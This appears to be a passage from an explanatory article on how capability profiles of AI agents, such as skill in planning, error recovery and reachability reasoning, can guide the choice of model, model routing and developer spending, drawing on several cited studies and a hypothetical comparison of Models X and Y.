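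Outside coding, task length is a weaker predictor of what agents find difficult. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a computer, 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the gap to the demands of seeing and interacting with the screen.

### Decisions that a profile would change

A profile won't change every choice between models. Prunty and colleagues estimated profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI and found that all six had much the same shape. They also asked 410 employees which capabilities their work requires, and the answers shared a common core that includes planning, memory and language. When models have similar profiles and jobs have similar requirements, the model with the highest overall level will usually be the best choice for all of the jobs. Two of the six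 models stood out in planning and in integrating information, but they also had the highest overall levels.

Separate skill scores do help when choosing which model should answer each question. Arda and colleagues used their skill scores to pick a cheap but capable model for each question. At one setting, this matched the strongest model's accuracy for a quarter of the cost. A single ability score per model would be enough for that saving, because it would allow easy questions to be sent to cheap models. But at 37% of the cost, the combination of models beat the strongest one by 3.7 percentage points. That couldn't happen if models differed in only one ability, because the strongest model would then be the best choice for every question.

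A profile would also help a developer decide what to pay for. In Huang and colleagues' study, larger models and longer reasoning made models better at working out an action's effects, but hardly better at working out what is reachable. A developer whose agent misjudges what is reachable would waste money on a larger model, and might not notice if the overall score rose. An agent that plans well but recovers badly from errors may need better checks and a way to undo its actions. If planning is the weakness, the agent may do better when a person writes the plan.

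Models X and Y have equal overall time horizons, so a company could not use that figure alone to choose between them. A company whose tasks rarely go wrong, or whose staff check each step, should choose X, which has more than twice Y's horizon when little recovery is needed. A company that leaves an agent alone with unreliable data and misleading examples should choose Y.
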